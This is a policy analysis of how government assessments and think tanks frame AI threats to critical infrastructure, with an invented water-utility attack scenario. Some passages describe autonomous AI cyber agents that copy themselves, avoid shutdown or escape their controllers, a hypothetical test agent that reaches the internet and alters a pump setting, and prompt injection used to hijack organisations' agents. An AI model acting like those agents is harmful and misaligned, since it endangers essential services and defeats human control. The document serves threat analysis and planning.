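# Incremental and discontinuous framings of the AI threat to critical infrastructure

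## Infrastructure threat assessments and the two ways they treat AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would stop essential services, such as electricity, water, hospitals, transport and finance. Governments and operators decide how to protect these systems partly by using threat assessments, which describe who might attack, how they might do it, how likely an attack is and what would result. Government analysts have mostly treated artificial intelligence in these assessments as a way to make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more frequent. Some AI safety researchers and think tanks argue that planners should also prepare for attacks unlike past ones in scale or kind.

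### Who writes threat assessments and who uses them

Defence Intelligence, the intelligence arm of the British defence ministry, tells the public that an intelligence assessment either explains something that has happened or predicts what might happen next. Assessments of AI are mostly predictions, so they depend on assumptions about how fast the technology will improve. PHIA, the office that sets professional standards for British intelligence analysts, asks them to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to understand what follows if an assumption proves wrong.

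Intelligence and cyber agencies write the broadest assessments. In the United States, the law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to present one to Congress every year. According to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), it is written for the president, the cabinet, policymakers and members of the armed forces. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber threats, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* in May 2025. The report combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and is written for everyone from sole traders to large organisations.

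Sector regulators have a narrower focus. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024) gives water utilities a starting estimate of how probable each type of deliberate attack is. Homeland security departments coordinate across sectors. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote guidance for the federal agencies that had to assess AI risks to the sectors they oversee. Congressional auditors criticised this guidance in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) because it did not have those agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how probable one was. Both measurements would help anyone choosing between the two views of AI.

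An assessment affects a utility's plans most directly where a law requires the utility to assess its own risks. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, write an emergency response plan that incorporates the findings, and review both at least every five years. The smallest systems covered have until 30 December 2026 to certify the latest review of their emergency plans. Utilities may assess their risks by any suitable method, but EPA offers its baseline figures as a starting point. Legislators use assessments too. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, used NCSC incident counts to brief members on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would reform the country's 2018 network security regulations and was still before the House of Commons in May 2026.

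The assessments are more loosely connected to budgets. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that tracks vulnerabilities in real time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The government has also committed £40 million to a unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents, meaning AI systems that act outside what their developer or operator authorised. The NCSC published its annual review ten days after the October announcement, and an outsider cannot tell how much of the money any particular assessment prompted. The spending spans both views of AI. A vulnerability centre speeds up a job defenders already do, whereas a unit for uncontrolled agents makes sense only if AI systems can themselves become sources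 of attacks.

Exercises depend on threat assessments because the people who play the attacker need to know whom to imitate. The NCSC plans to launch a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme later in 2026. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the scheme will give customers assurance about the firms that sell such simulations.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

EPA takes its definition of risk from an American water industry standard:

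Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

For a deliberate act, threat is the probability that someone attempts it within a year. Analysts estimate it from the intent and capability of possible attackers. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Consequence covers deaths, injuries, money lost, environmental damage and interrupted service, for both the utility and the people it supplies.

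EPA's default annual values for the threat term vary widely by type of attack. They range from one in a million to one in 100,000 for an armed assault on a utility or the deliberate contamination of its water, and from 1 to 10 per cent for physical sabotage. The value for a cyberattack is 1, because EPA assumes that the average water system will face at least one attempt every year.

A probability cannot rise above 1, so a threat term already set to 1 cannot reflect additional attempts made possible by AI. Suppose that cheaper tools lead ten groups to try where one tried before. The analyst has to put the whole change into vulnerability. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. A utility that copies the default threat value and leaves its old vulnerability estimate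 alone will miss this increase. EPA names AI among the factors that are making water systems more vulnerable, but does not quantify the effect. Its defaults also come from incidents that American water systems have publicly reported, so they are a sound guide as long as future attacks resemble earlier ones.

A threat assessment needs to distinguish capability (what an attacker can do), intention (what the attacker wants) and effect (what happens to the service). ODNI describes states and ransomware groups breaking into infrastructure networks partly to create options for future disruption, so they may have the capability without ever forming the intention to use it. An intruder who is only looking around a control network can also knock out its communications by accident, an effect that nobody intended. Tests of AI systems mainly measure capability. A high score on a cyber range, a simulated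 network for testing attack and defence skills, does not show who would use the system or whether any town would lose its water.

### The probability yardstick

British analysts express likelihood in a fixed vocabulary. The official guide, the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), divides the scale into seven bands:

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
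| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more precise than it is. The gaps between the bands are also meant to avoid implying too much precision.

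Some of the terms used for likelihood imply a higher probability than a casual reader would suppose. In 2025, NCSC analysts judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely" to arrive by 2027, which meant a probability between one in four and one in three. Few operators would leave a risk of that size out of their plans if the harm were serious.

The UK government guide also has analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from its likelihood. The rating reflects the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is, so two judgements of "unlikely" can deserve very different levels of trust. The NCSC's published 2025 assessment gives no confidence ratings, though it warns that technical surprise is likely.

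### IT, OT and the stages of an intrusion

A water utility runs two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as billing, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that run physical processes by reading sensors, starting pumps and opening valves. If an attack stays in the IT, the utility loses money and data. A cyberattack changes what comes out of the tap only if it affects the OT, either directly or by frightening the operator into shutting it down.

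Many utilities connect the two, often so that staff can monitor equipment remotely. Poor separation has helped attackers cross from one to the other, according to a 2025 bulletin from the EPA and WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing centre.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) gives the standard description of such an attack. It extends a model that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin devised for office networks, and it splits the campaign into an intrusion and an attack proper. During the intrusion, the attacker researches the target, prepares tools, gets in, secures lasting access and explores the network. This stage resembles espionage, and the campaign often ends there because information can be worth more to the attacker than damage. In the second stage, the attacker develops an attack tailored to one installation,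 tests it on similar or identical equipment, and then carries it out.

The extra work is necessary because engineers build each plant differently. To produce a predictable physical result, an attacker has to understand the process, the design decisions behind it and the safety systems around it. Interrupting a control system is much easier than steering it to a chosen outcome. Attackers can also skip most of the intrusion if an operator leaves control equipment exposed to the internet. Assante and Lee were writing about human attackers a decade ago, so they identify the skills the work requires but don't address whether a machine could now supply them.

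### An invented attack on a water utility

A team working for a hostile state might want to cut off a utility's water supply to a town of 40,000 people for several days. A state is a reasonable choice of attacker for this example. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture in which the NCSC's chief executive said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75 per cent of them were linked to states.

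The team begins with reconnaissance, gathering what the utility, its staff and its suppliers have made public and working out which systems and people matter. This is slow reading and sorting, and AI saves labour without replacing anyone with rare skills. In 2025, NCSC analysts were already almost certain that attackers used AI for reconnaissance.

Next the team needs a way in. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began through one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, and remote access services. AI again saves labour here, by drafting convincing messages and checking many systems for known weaknesses. But finding an undiscovered flaw has been specialist work, so an AI system that does it alone has replaced a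 skilled person.

Once inside the office network, the team has to stay unnoticed, often for months, while it looks for documents about the plant and a path to the OT. AI can sort the stolen files quickly. Deciding what to touch, recognising that a defender has become suspicious, and changing the plan are harder because they require judgement. For these tasks, an AI agent, a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction between them, would have to take the place of an experienced intruder. If the utility has separated its networks well, the campaign may stall at this point whether people or AI are running it.

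If the team does reach the OT, it also needs someone who understands water supply, because a crude interruption may achieve very little. The town's storage tanks hold a reserve, alarms will alert the operators, and safety devices may stop the equipment before it is damaged. To keep the supply off for days, the team has to work out how these parts interact and then test its plan, perhaps on equipment it has to buy. AI would have to replace a process engineer as well as a hacker, and even good advice from a model would not provide the test equipment.

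The team then stops the pumps. Even with the attackers' capability and intention unchanged, the outcome depends heavily on the utility. If its staff can drive to the site and run the pumps by hand (a form of fallback operation), the reserve may last until pressure recovers, and customers may notice nothing. If nobody on shift knows how, the tanks empty and the town loses its water.

A criminal gang with far less knowledge might cause a similar outage by locking the office computers for ransom, if managers cannot tell how far the intruders have got and shut down the OT as a precaution. The gang needs no engineer for this attack, so AI that only saves labour could make it more common.

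### The two framings

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, divides AI risks to infrastructure into two categories. The first, which is the subject here, is the malicious use of AI against infrastructure. The second is the risk that AI installed within infrastructure fails or has weaknesses that attackers exploit.

The incremental framing treats AI as a threat multiplier that helps existing attackers carry out known kinds of attack faster, more often and with more success, but creates no new attackers or methods.

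Under the discontinuous framing, AI could change the scale or kind of attack so much that plans based on past experience would fail. Planners should therefore prepare for unprecedented events, such as autonomous attacks, in which an AI agent carries out every step without a skilled human directing it.

In the invented town, someone with the incremental view expects more intruders to reach the office network, but expects most to stop when they need an engineer's knowledge to go further. Someone with the discontinuous view doubts that this barrier will last. If one AI system could supply both the intruder's judgement and the engineer's knowledge, whoever controlled it could attack hundreds of utilities at once, and an uncontrolled agent might attack one on its own.

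Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, expressed both ideas when she presented the American assessment in March 2026. She told senators that innovation in AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats. She also called for humans to stay in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people", but didn't say how likely that threat was.

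## The incremental framing in official assessments

Britain's NCSC has published the fullest official case for the incremental framing, in three assessments of AI and cyberattacks between January 2024 and November 2026. All three address nearly the same question, so readers can compare them to see which judgements changed.

### British judgements from 2024 to 2026

In NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, analysts looked two years ahead. They were almost certain that AI would make cyberattacks more numerous and more damaging, but they expected the threat to 2025 to come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing attack methods. They also rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers with each part of an intrusion:

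| Task | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled criminals, hackers for hire, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Building malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
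| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Removing stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

On this scale, "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift". Analysts expected AI to help most with deception, since a language model can write a convincing email without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal phishing. They expected it to help least with moving from the first compromised computer to others on the same network. In the hypothetical attack on a water utility, this is when the intruders look for a path from the office to the pumps. On the 2024 ratings, AI would help more attackers get into the utility's office network but do little to help them get further.

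The analysts' forecast of gradual change rested partly on the assumption that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI (AI advanced enough to reshape society) would happen in the period. They wanted that assumption kept under review because a breakthrough could change how attackers write malware and find unknown flaws.

The May 2025 assessment covered the period to 2027 and kept the main conclusion. The NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", meaning new routes of attack. But its analysts now thought the most significant development would come from AI that helps attackers find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure, and the analysts were almost certain that AI would shorten that time further.

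They also applied the judgement to infrastructure, which the 2024 analysts had not discussed. They judged that faster exploitation was highly likely to add to the threat to critical infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly where OT was poorly secured. They expected more kinds of attacker to benefit. Only the most capable states would use AI to its full potential, but skilled criminals would probably sell AI tools as a service to people who could not build them.

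On 3 November 2026 the agency published its annual review together with NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which carries the projections forward to 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reported from the launch that the agency considered it "highly likely" that criminals seeking money would use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028. The agency also expected states including Russia and China to use AI routinely in their cyber operations. "Highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent on the official probability yardstick. The trade association techUK wrote in its summary that such malware would "likely" feature in a ransomware attack on infrastructure, which means 55 to 75 per cent and understates the agency's estimate by about 20 points.

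ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in June it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known flaws in the old technology that infrastructure still runs on. At the November launch he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. In his view, organisations had tolerated weaknesses for too long, and attackers could now find and exploit them on a scale nobody had previously imagined. He did not think AI had created new ways to attack.

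The claim about methods has therefore stayed the same across three assessments, while the expected size of the problem has grown. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. By late 2026 the NCSC's view of how attackers work was still incremental, but its view of how much they might do was closer to discontinuous, because the discontinuous framing also covers changes of scale. An operator that planned its defences and repair crews around the last ten years of incidents could be overwhelmed by an unprecedented number of attacks, even if it recognised every technique.

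The NCSC strengthened its language again a month later. In a December 2026 blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Wording used by allied governments

The United States, Australia and New Zealand mostly describe the threat as Britain does. In March 2026, the American director of national intelligence treated AI as a threat multiplier when she told senators that it would probably accelerate cyber threats. New Zealand's NCSC, a government cyber agency with the same name as Britain's, said in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and makes attacks faster and more complex. Its public guidance, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*,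 warns that attackers will use newly discovered flaws faster and on a larger scale than before.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which runs Australia's cyber security centre, argued in its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, so an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. American water utilities may go five years between reviews of their assumptions.

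The joint statement behind these announcements is harder to call incremental. On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote that they expected the most advanced AI models to exceed the industry's expectations (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They described the models as "fundamentally transforming" both attack and defence, and put the timescale at months. The US National Security Agency published the same text, so within about three months American officials had described AI both as an accelerant and as a transformation.

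It is still fair to say that these governments mostly hold the incremental view of attack methods and remedies. Alongside the talk of transformation, ASD told leaders to strengthen foundational security practices and reduce their exposure, which agencies already recommended before anyone worried about AI. The claim is weaker for how large or sudden the change will be. The allies also share intelligence and drafted this statement together, so their similar wording isn't independent confirmation, and governments outside the alliance may see the matter differently.

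### The argument, premise by premise

The NCSC's judgements imply an argument that it has not formally set out. It judges that attackers have so far used AI to improve known methods, that most intrusions succeed through old weaknesses, that serious attacks still need skilled people, and that defenders gain from the same tools as attackers. If all of these are true, the defences that organisations already know about remain the right ones.

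#### Attackers have used AI to improve known methods

The evidence for the incremental framing is direct observation. In 2025 the NCSC was almost certain that attackers were already using AI to research victims, find and exploit flaws, deceive people, write basic malware and process stolen data, all of which human attackers had done before. More recent observations show the same pattern among states. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers, who were already established attackers, have improved their tools by retraining openly available models for their own intelligence needs.

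But observation only covers attacks that somebody noticed. Defenders recognise many intrusions by comparing them with earlier ones, so a truly new method is among the most likely to be missing from the record. This matters more for spying than for sabotage. An intruder using an unfamiliar technique might sit inside a power company's network undetected for a year, whereas investigators would have looked for the cause of a city-wide blackout. The record is therefore decent evidence that no new method has yet caused a major outage, but poor evidence about what attackers have ready. If Australia's agency is right that risk assumptions go out of date within months, the record is also a poor guide to next year's attacks.

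The NCSC also made an exception for AI systems that organisations connect to company networks and to OT. An attacker can hijack such a system by planting instructions in text that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The NCSC called this an "additional threat vector" and was almost certain that attackers would exploit it. It therefore ruled out novel vectors only where attackers use AI as a tool, since an AI system with access to an operator's plant is itself a new way in.

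#### Most intrusions succeed through old weaknesses

techUK reports from the 2026 annual review that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak passwords and people who can be deceived. The finding that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes points the same way. Infrastructure has plenty of old weaknesses to exploit. As ITPro notes, the energy sector still runs systems that their designers never meant to connect to the internet. Anthony Young, chief executive of Bridewell, a company that secures British infrastructure, told Infosecurity Magazine that recent attacks on supermarket refrigeration systems continued a problem the industry had seen for years with internet-connected cameras and heating.

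The 88 per cent figure supports less than it appears to, because it counts routes of attack, and a familiar route can lead to a new weakness. An attacker who breaks in through a public website may be using a flaw that the software's maker fixed three years ago, or one that nobody else knows about. Both count as exploitation of a public-facing application.

Attackers also tend to take the easiest way in that works. Old weaknesses have been easy to exploit because anyone can look them up, while unknown flaws have been hard to exploit because finding them took specialists. AI could narrow that gap. The NCSC's DROMOS project uses advanced AI to look for flaws in government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK. Some may prove harmless. Still, if a defender can produce a list like that in a pilot, an attacker with a similar model probably can too, and the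 share of intrusions that rely on old weaknesses could fall. Fixing old weaknesses would remain worthwhile, because an attacker has little reason to use an unknown flaw while the default password still works, but it would protect less than the present figures imply.

#### Serious attacks still need skilled people

In January 2024 the NCSC expected that malware development, finding vulnerabilities and moving through networks would continue to rely on human expertise, so AI would mainly help attackers who were already skilled. In 2025 its analysts wrote that skilled attackers would have to stay "in the loop". Attacking infrastructure also requires an engineer's knowledge of the plant, which is another reason to believe that skilled people will still be needed.

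Events have challenged this premise the most. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated office network without human help. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and that no human defenders were trying to stop them. Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the test did not show a model could evade a capable security team. The test also involved no OT, so although it provides some evidence on whether a machine can replace the hacker, it leaves open whether one can replace the engineer.

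The premise was weaker than it looked even before that test. The 2024 analysts saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to just under 50 per cent) that expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread. Attacks can also depend on skilled people without being limited by how few there are. For example, one expert could build a tool and rent it to 500 customers, whose attacks would all depend on that expert's skill.

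#### Defenders gain from the same tools

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would partly offset the threat by improving detection and helping developers build safer systems, though its analysts wanted more work on how much difference this would make. By December the agency was more optimistic, expecting AI to do more for cyber defence than for any adversary, as Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head* reported from that year's annual review. There are sensible grounds for this optimism, since a defender can run a model on its own source code, which an outside attacker often can't see, and a software maker that fixes a flaw before release protects every customer at once.

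Five months later, in May 2025, the agency was worried about who would get these benefits. It saw only a "remote chance", at most 5 per cent, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It considered a divide almost certain between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that were more vulnerable. The 2026 review again warned of a widening gap. Even if AI helps defence more than attack on average, it could still leave a small water company worse off, because attackers will look for organisations that have fallen behind.

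An attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but a defender has to obtain a fix, test it and install it, and a plant operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Young complained that flaws are already being discovered faster than many organisations can test and deploy patches. Some equipment will never get a patch. In Britain, legacy systems make up about 28 per cent of the government's technology, according to a January 2026 government plan that techUK cites. Finding more flaws in a controller that its manufacturer no longer supports strengthens the case for replacing it, but doesn't provide the money to do so.

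#### Known defences remain the right ones

The NCSC has held to this conclusion even as its warnings became more urgent. In November 2026 it said that existing tools, standards and frameworks work against both conventional and AI-powered attacks. Haigh repeated the point after the December tests. His recommendations, as Infosecurity Magazine lists them, include taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, protecting administrators' accounts, keeping tested backups and practising incident response. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it was now urgent.

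This logic is sound, within limits. Defences that remove the opportunity to attack don't depend on predicting who the attacker will be. Disconnecting a pump controller from the internet, for example, protects it from both people and AI agents because neither can then reach it directly.

But the right kind of defence can still be inadequate. Haigh also asked organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. A software company might meet the first request by adding staff and automation, but a hospital or water utility may be unable to meet either without interrupting its services. For such operators, following the old advice urgently enough means changing how they run those services. Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, also went beyond prevention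 in remarks quoted in ITPro's report on the 2026 annual review, telling organisations to prepare for disruption and make sure they could maintain essential services through it.

Despite their weak points, the four premises give operators good reason to start with the familiar measures. They are much weaker evidence that those measures will be enough, because three of the premises describe how attacks have worked so far, while the conclusion is about future attacks.

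### How much harm an incremental change can do

People sometimes hear "incremental" as "small". A simple formula shows why that is a mistake:

Harm = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

This formula counts attempts, so its first term can exceed 1, unlike the first term in EPA's formula for risk. AI can raise every term without new methods. Cheaper reconnaissance and automated phishing allow more attempts. Better lures and faster exploitation raise the success rate. The loss can also grow. The 2024 analysts were almost certain that faster analysis of stolen data would make attacks more damaging.

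Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year on the organisations in some sector, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs £1 million. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any others:

| | Attempts | Success rate | Average loss | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 2% | £1m | £20m |
| More attempts, more successes | 3,000 | 3% | £1m | £90m |
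| Higher losses as well | 3,000 | 3% | £1.5m | £135m |

In the second row, attempts have tripled and the success rate has risen by half. Together these changes multiply total harm by 4.5, though neither would seem revolutionary to an analyst studying one attack at a time. If the average loss also rises by half, total harm is nearly seven times its original level.

By the same calculation, if there are 3,000 attempts and each success causes £1 million of harm, total harm returns to £20 million only if the success rate falls to about 0.67 per cent. Defenders would have to cut the success rate to a third of its level before AI just to keep losses the same. Better versions of familiar defences might achieve this, but keeping last year's defences and budget would not.

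The formula treats the average loss as fixed however many attacks succeed, which is reasonable while incidents are scattered and repair crews can reach each one. It will understate the harm if many organisations need the same help in the same week.

### What "unlikely" meant in the 2025 assessment

The May 2025 forecast most relevant to the discontinuous framing put the chance that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" would be developed by 2027 at 25 to 35 per cent ("unlikely"). The interpretation of this forecast depends heavily on its exact wording.

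The analysts judged whether such attacks would be developed, not whether anyone would use them to cut off a town's water. Their forecast covers only advanced attacks, though a crude automated attack could be enough against a utility that has left its control equipment open to the internet. The probability is for the whole period from May 2025, while the figures EPA supplies are annual.

The next sentence of the assessment does not fit well with this one. The NCSC wrote that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop", without giving a probability. If there was at least a one in four chance that fully automated advanced attacks would arrive, there was roughly the same chance that skilled people would not be needed. A reader who remembered only the second sentence would be more certain than the analysts were.

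They also warned, near the start, that "technical surprise is likely". On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 per cent, so they thought it more probable than not that the technology would develop in ways they had not foreseen. Surprises can be disappointments, so the warning doesn't simply push the 25 to 35 per cent upwards, but planners should treat that range as uncertain and review it often. By December 2026 the NCSC was itself telling organisations that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

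Even taken at face value, the 2025 probability was large enough to affect a national plan. The middle of the band is a 30 per cent chance that someone develops such an attack in the period. The other figures here are guesses for illustration, namely a 20 per cent chance that somebody then uses it against British infrastructure and a 10 per cent chance that the attempt causes a major outage costing £10 billion. The three probabilities multiply to 0.6 per cent, which gives an expected loss of £60 million. That is three times the £20 million of ordinary harm in the earlier example, even though the outage will most probably never happen. Different guesses would give a much larger or smaller figure, but it would not be zero unless "unlikely" meant "won't happen", which is not what the analysts wrote.

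## The case for expecting a discontinuity

In 2025 the NCSC's analysts thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027, but several groups of researchers want governments to prepare for them anyway. They call the coming change "structural" or "fundamentally new", though they don't all mean the same thing. People use "discontinuous" for at least four different events, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others.

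### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

A discontinuity in AI itself may mean that AI systems suddenly start improving much faster. It may also mean that they improve at their usual rate but cross a threshold, so that they can do something this year that they could not do last year.

"Discontinuity" can also describe attacks. It may mean a change of scale, with many more attacks than anyone has had to handle, or many more at once, or a change in kind, such as an attack with no human operator.

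The invented water utility shows how each of these can happen alone. Suppose a developer releases a model whose hacking ability is far above the trend. The hostile state's team uses it and reaches the utility's office network in a day instead of a month. But the utility has separated its networks well, so the team gets stuck where it would have before, and the town is about as safe as it was even though the trend has broken.

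In another version, models improve at the usual rate. Each year the team asks the latest model to work out how the pumps, storage tanks, alarms and safety devices interact. For the first three years, the resulting plan would trip a safety device within minutes. In the fourth year the plan works, so the team no longer needs a process engineer, even though test scores rose no faster that year than before. AI has crossed a threshold, but the attack is still one human team attacking one town.

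The scale of attacks could change without any advance in AI. A gang might rent out a ransomware kit that is built around a two-year-old model and breaks in using stolen passwords and well-known flaws. If the rental price fell far enough, the gang's customers could lock the office computers of 300 utilities in a fortnight. Managers at each utility would recognise everything about the attack, but they would still wait weeks for specialists who were busy at the others.

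Finally, a software company might be testing an AI agent when a configuration mistake lets it reach the internet. The agent finds the utility's remote access page, tries the default password and changes a pump setting. A competent teenager could have done the same, and the agent harms only one utility. But there is no attacker for the police to arrest or the government to deter, and no motive to help predict the next target.

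The discontinuous framing is a claim about the scale and kind of threat. A break or threshold in AI progress matters to an operator only if it changes one of these. So the framing could be right even if AI progress is smooth, and a sudden jump in progress wouldn't be enough to prove it.

### Who argues for which kind of change

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) makes the boldest claim that there will be a change in kind. It concerns AI agents that states build to plan and carry out cyber operations entirely autonomously. Dubber and Lazar, researchers at the Australian National University, criticize books on cyber security for treating AI as an incremental help to attackers and defenders.

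They begin by comparing AI agents to physical weapons. An armed robot that escapes its controllers will run out of fuel and ammunition, so they liken its escape to an industrial accident. An agent that can copy itself across the internet has no such limit. They also expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services gives a state leverage. Small states might want a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their leadership or cuts them off from the internet. The resulting arms race would tempt states to use agents before testing them properly.

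Dubber and Lazar think most of the parts for such an agent already exist, so their argument does not require a break in the trend. They call its development inevitable, and so predict that AI will cross a threshold. They are more careful about the disaster that might follow, which they describe as credible, and they define catastrophic risk to include events of "low or unknown probability".

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the threshold more exactly. The agent would have to match, without supervision, ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, which is about the level of the largest ransomware gangs. It would also need skills that a human gang takes for granted, such as obtaining computers and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown. Two IAPS researchers, Jam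 Kraprayoon and Shaun Ee, wrote a shorter version for the website Just Security.

To guess when such agents might arrive, IAPS used the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It set the target at a month's work, or about 192 hours, and counted how many times the present length would have to double:

Doublings needed = log₂(target length ÷ present length)

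| Type of task | Starting point | Present length | Doublings needed | Time per doubling | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 4.9 | 7 months | Late 2028 |
| Cyber operations | Mid-2025 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 7.2 | 8 months | Spring 2030 |

IAPS calls this a sketch, and the dates change a lot with the inputs. If the length of software tasks doubled every four months, the first row would give August 2027. If an attacker needed AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the starting length would fall to 55 minutes and the same row would give the middle of 2030. The method assumes a smooth trend, so it can only predict when that trend will cross a threshold.

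IAPS expects a change of scale as ordinary criminal groups acquire skills that only elite intelligence units have now. Its illustrative timetable is gradual. The first agents would cost tens of millions of dollars, and only the United States and China could build them. Other states and perhaps organised criminals would have them one to three years later, and technically able individuals with a few thousand dollars after three to seven years. On this timetable, most American water utilities would have a five-yearly review of their plans before the cheapest agents reached the public.

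IAPS is more tentative about loss of control. It doubts that early agents could sustain themselves without their operators, but wants governments to prepare because the consequences could be catastrophic. It also argues that cyber weapons make poor threats, because a state that proves it has access to a rival's power grid also shows the rival what to fix. This is a reason to question part of Dubber and Lazar's case, since a dead hand can deter only those who know about it and so has the same problem.

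IAPS researchers have made stronger and weaker versions of the argument elsewhere. IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs* summarises an article in which Brianna Rosen and Kraprayoon call autonomous cyber agents a "fundamentally new category" of threat. But in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues write that agents are already making attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, which is also consistent with the NCSC's incremental view. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the kind of threat and the second about its scale.

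In *When AI Agents Attack* (2026), written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the change has already begun and that agents alter "the structure of the threat environment" as well as its speed. Attackers can hand decisions to software, use one operator to run a great many agents at once, and hijack the agents that organisations use themselves. Csernatoni and Pawlak also worry that misbehaving agents could become semi-independent attackers. Yet they expect states and criminals to go on choosing the objectives, so most of what they describe is a change of scale. Hijacking trusted agents is a new method, but the NCSC had already accepted this in 2025.

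The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI without saying which is right: that it is an overhyped technology, a powerful but normal one like electricity, or the beginning of autonomous systems that people may be unable to control. Only people with the third view expect AI to become an attacker in its own right. The report asks policymakers to state which view they are assuming and what evidence would change their minds. The Federation is a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, and it wrote the report with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology.

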